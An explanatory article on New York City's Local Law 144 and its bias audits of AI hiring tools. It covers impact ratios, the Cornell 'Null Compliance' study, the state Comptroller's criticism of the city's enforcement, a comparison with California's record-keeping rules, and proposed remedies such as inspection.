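Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have the AI tools they use to screen job applicants audited for bias every year and to publish the results. But each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its tool, and the city has no list of the employers that use such tools. When researchers looked for the published audits, they could not tell employers that were breaking the law from those it did not apply to. An auditor can sample refused benefit claims, by contrast, because the agency has a list of them.

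### What employers have to do

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI and "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion in assessing people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion. This includes early screening as well as the final choice, but not searching a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people have not applied yet.

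An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor does not need the city's approval, but must not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The employer must publish a summary of the audit with its date, the source of the data, and the results for each sex and racial or ethnic group. It must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. It can do this with a general notice on its careers page.

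Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to act on a bad audit result, though other laws ban discrimination. The vendor has no duty to arrange an audit.

### What an impact ratio measures

The main figure in a bias audit compares how often the tool passes members of one group with how often it passes the most successful group:

**impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate**

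Suppose a retailer's tool screens 1,000 applicants for bookkeeping jobs.

| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 180 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 100 | 25% | 0.83 |

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, holds that a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The women's ratio is just above 0.8. But the auditor must also calculate ratios for racial and ethnic groups and for their combinations with sex. If the tool passed eight of 50 Hispanic women (16%) and 32% of white men, the combination with the highest pass rate, the ratio for Hispanic women would be 0.50. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which here means fewer than 20 people.

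Employers that use the same tool may pool their data, which can hide a low ratio at one employer. If the tool passes 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,700 of 10,000 women across all the employers, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.90. At one employer, though, it might have passed 150 of 500 men and only 75 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.50. The audit also doesn't have to measure whether the tool picks people who would do the job well, so a tool that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every large group.

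An impact ratio also does not show how the tool assessed a particular person. Suppose Dana Whitfield, one of the 300 women it rejected, listed her eight years of bookkeeping experience in the right-hand column of her CV, and the software read only the left. To find this omission, a reviewer would need the text the tool extracted from her CV, her score, the pass mark, and a note of whether a recruiter looked at the original. Local Law 144 does not require the employer to keep any of these.

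### The search of 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 published audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York City, they found 14 audits and 12 notices. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses.

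These numbers look like mass disobedience, but the study lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and several of them are lawful.

| Why a search might find nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Depends on how it uses the tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be public |
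| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Depends on where |
| It has not heard of the law | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but chose not to publish it | Yes, if it still uses the tool |

The study calls this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can confirm that some employers complied but not that any particular employer failed to. The search results are consistent with full compliance with the duty to publish, if only the 14 employers with published audits were using covered tools, and with 10% compliance, if 140 of the 267 were.

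Even the 14 may be too high a count of covered employers, because some may have published an audit out of caution. One posted its audit under a long disclaimer that the law did not apply to its tool. But when the researchers emailed employers to check their findings, two supplied audits that the students had missed. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

### The same tool, inside and outside the law

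Those 23 employers may well have been right. Under DCWP's rules, a tool "substantially assists or replaces" discretion only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. The law could therefore cover only one of two retailers that use the same software. If one gives the score 40% of the weight, the interview 35% and references 25%, the law applies. If the other gives the score 33%, the interview 34% and references 33%, then by its stated weights the law does not apply. Applicants fill in the same online form at both and cannot see the weights.

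Before the rules were final, Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* objected that they seemed to cover only tools that entirely or predominantly replaced human judgement, although the law also mentions tools that assist it. According to *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, an article from the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, employers can properly say that they are not covered as long as human managers play the predominant role. The article also describes state bills that would close the gap and let applicants sue both employers and vendors.

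The audits that employers publish probably give too favourable a picture. Of the 386 impact ratios that *Null Compliance* examined, only nine were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools fall below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may simply have stopped using the tool in the city, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

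### What the state auditors found

DCWP could ask employers questions that the students could not, but it seldom did. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results that December. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

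Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. Because these are only potential violations and one company could account for several, the finding doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. It does suggest that DCWP's reviews were superficial. The agency's staff had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

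All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the comparison did not cover employers that had published none. The state auditors looked for those employers in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints, which DCWP had not routinely searched.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and few of them reached it. When the state auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, the helpline misdirected 75% of the calls and told one caller to complain to the employer. A better helpline would solve only part of the problem, because applicants whose employer gave no notice will rarely know that it used a tool. Yet in its guide, DCWP asks people to give the name and type of the tool and any notice they received.

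DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance because the agency had hardly looked for any. It cited limited resources and accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations that the state auditors had found.

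*Null Compliance* criticized the law for giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's Office found that the law allows such investigations but that DCWP rarely conducted them. If so, the city could have started inspecting employers without new legislation.

### What changed in 2026

The rules on scope did not change, and no amendment seems imminent. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, does not include hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

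The agency has changed more. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, took over as commissioner around the start of the year. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a strategy of enforcing existing laws. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) recounts that in September Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. DCWP also published a policy statement, which WilmerHale connects with Local Law 144, warning companies against using algorithms in ways that harm workers. The biggest case so far, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay, not hiring software.

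On 20 October DCWP proposed a rule that would require companies to keep logs of every covered conversation with a customer-service chatbot for three years. If the city adopts it, customers who use these chatbots will be able to count on better records than job applicants rejected by hiring tools.

### California keeps the data but does not publish it

By contrast, California's employment rules, in force since 1 October 2025, do not require employers to publish bias audits. But Proskauer's *California’s New AI Employment Regulations Are Set to Go Into Effect* explains that employers must keep data from automated-decision systems for at least four years, including data provided by or about individual applicants and data reflecting decisions or outcomes. The minimum for logs under the EU's AI Act is six months. Reed Smith's *California Civil Rights Council makes final revisions to regulations*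 also lists selection criteria among the records employers must keep.

California's rules are also harder to escape. Fisher Phillips' *California Regulators Adopt New Discrimination Rules for Automated Decision Systems* quotes a definition that covers any computational process that "facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit. The second retailer could not avoid them by giving the interview one percentage point more weight than the score. Companies hired to recruit or screen applicants also count as employers.

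Whitfield's rejection shows what each set of rules offers an individual.

| What she wants to know | New York City | California |
|---|---|---|
| Did a tool assess her? | Only if the employer accepts that the law applies and gives notice | The employer's records should show it, but she may not know to ask |
| What did the tool take from her CV? | The bias audit will not show this | Her data should exist for four years |
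| Does the tool pass fewer women? | Yes, if there is a published audit, though the figures may be pooled | An investigator could calculate it if the records include applicants' sex |
| Why did the recruiter accept the score? | The bias audit will not show this | The selection criteria may help, but the recruiter may have written no reasons |

In California, Whitfield would still need someone to examine the records. According to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), people who have experienced employment discrimination can use the department's complaint process. But misreading a two-column CV is not discrimination unless, for example, it happens more often to a protected group or to people with a disability. The employer might keep complete evidence of an ordinary mistake for four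 years without anyone looking at it.

New York applicants who suspect discrimination now have a somewhat stronger legal position. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that since December 2025 state law has expressly allowed claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, even if the employer did not intend it. A published ratio of 0.50 for Hispanic women would be useful evidence in such a claim. The employer could answer that the tool was job-related and necessary, and that no less discriminatory method would have worked. A 2025 executive order, however, directs federal agencies to give such claims low priority.

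### Employers' objections

An annual audit is largely a fixed cost, so it is hardest on employers that hire few people. At a hypothetical price of $20,000 per audit, a firm that hired ten people a year would pay $2,000 per hire, while one that hired 1,000 would pay $20. Pooled audits reduce the burden, though they can hide local problems. Keeping scores and CVs for four years should cost much less, since the software already has them.

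Employers can also fairly complain that the law's scope is unclear. DLA Piper calls deciding whether the law covers a tool "a highly fact-specific analysis", and a small firm may get it wrong in good faith. A wider definition like California's would remove much of the doubt, but it would also cover tools that have little influence on anyone's prospects.

Confidentiality is the strongest objection. *Null Compliance* points out that an employer that publishes a low ratio may be giving evidence to its opponents in a discrimination case and gets no legal protection in return. The penalty for not publishing is up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If the chance of being caught were 1%, the expected penalty would be only $5,475, and a lawsuit could easily cost more. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review"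 of their audits, which can help keep the findings out of court. This is sensible advice for employers, but it leaves applicants with even less information.

Like any fuller record, a four-year archive of CVs, scores and data on race and sex also poses privacy risks, though an employer could reduce them by storing the race and sex data separately.

### Which remedy would have closed the gap

Public reporting did not work because employers reported only if they thought the law applied. It would have worked better if every sizeable employer with jobs in the city had to file a short statement. Employers that used no such tool would say so, and those that claimed the law did not cover their tool would give reasons. A missing statement would then be a breach. The EU's AI Act requires something similar of providers that claim an exemption. But an employer could still file a false statement, and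 readers could not check it.

Record retention would have preserved the evidence needed to check such statements, but only inspection could have tested whether employers had judged the law's scope correctly. Suppose an inspector visits the second retailer, which claims that the score counts for 33%. Its records show that 1,400 of its 2,000 applicants scored below 60, and that none of those 1,400 got an interview. The score seems to have decided the outcome for 70% of applicants, whatever its written weight. If the retailer had deleted the scores, the inspector would have had only the retailer's own description of how it hires.

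DCWP therefore needed to inspect employers, and it needed them to keep useful records. Inspecting a random sample would have been enough. If DCWP had examined 100 randomly chosen employers with jobs in the city and found that 30 used covered tools, it could have estimated the citywide share at 30%, give or take about nine percentage points. It could also have used the share of those 30 that had published an audit to estimate the compliance rate, which the students could not calculate.

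Inspection also partly answers the objection about confidentiality, because an inspector can examine a low ratio without publishing it online. The inspector would need technical help, though. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two audits that both report a ratio of 0.85 may therefore rest on quite different evidence.
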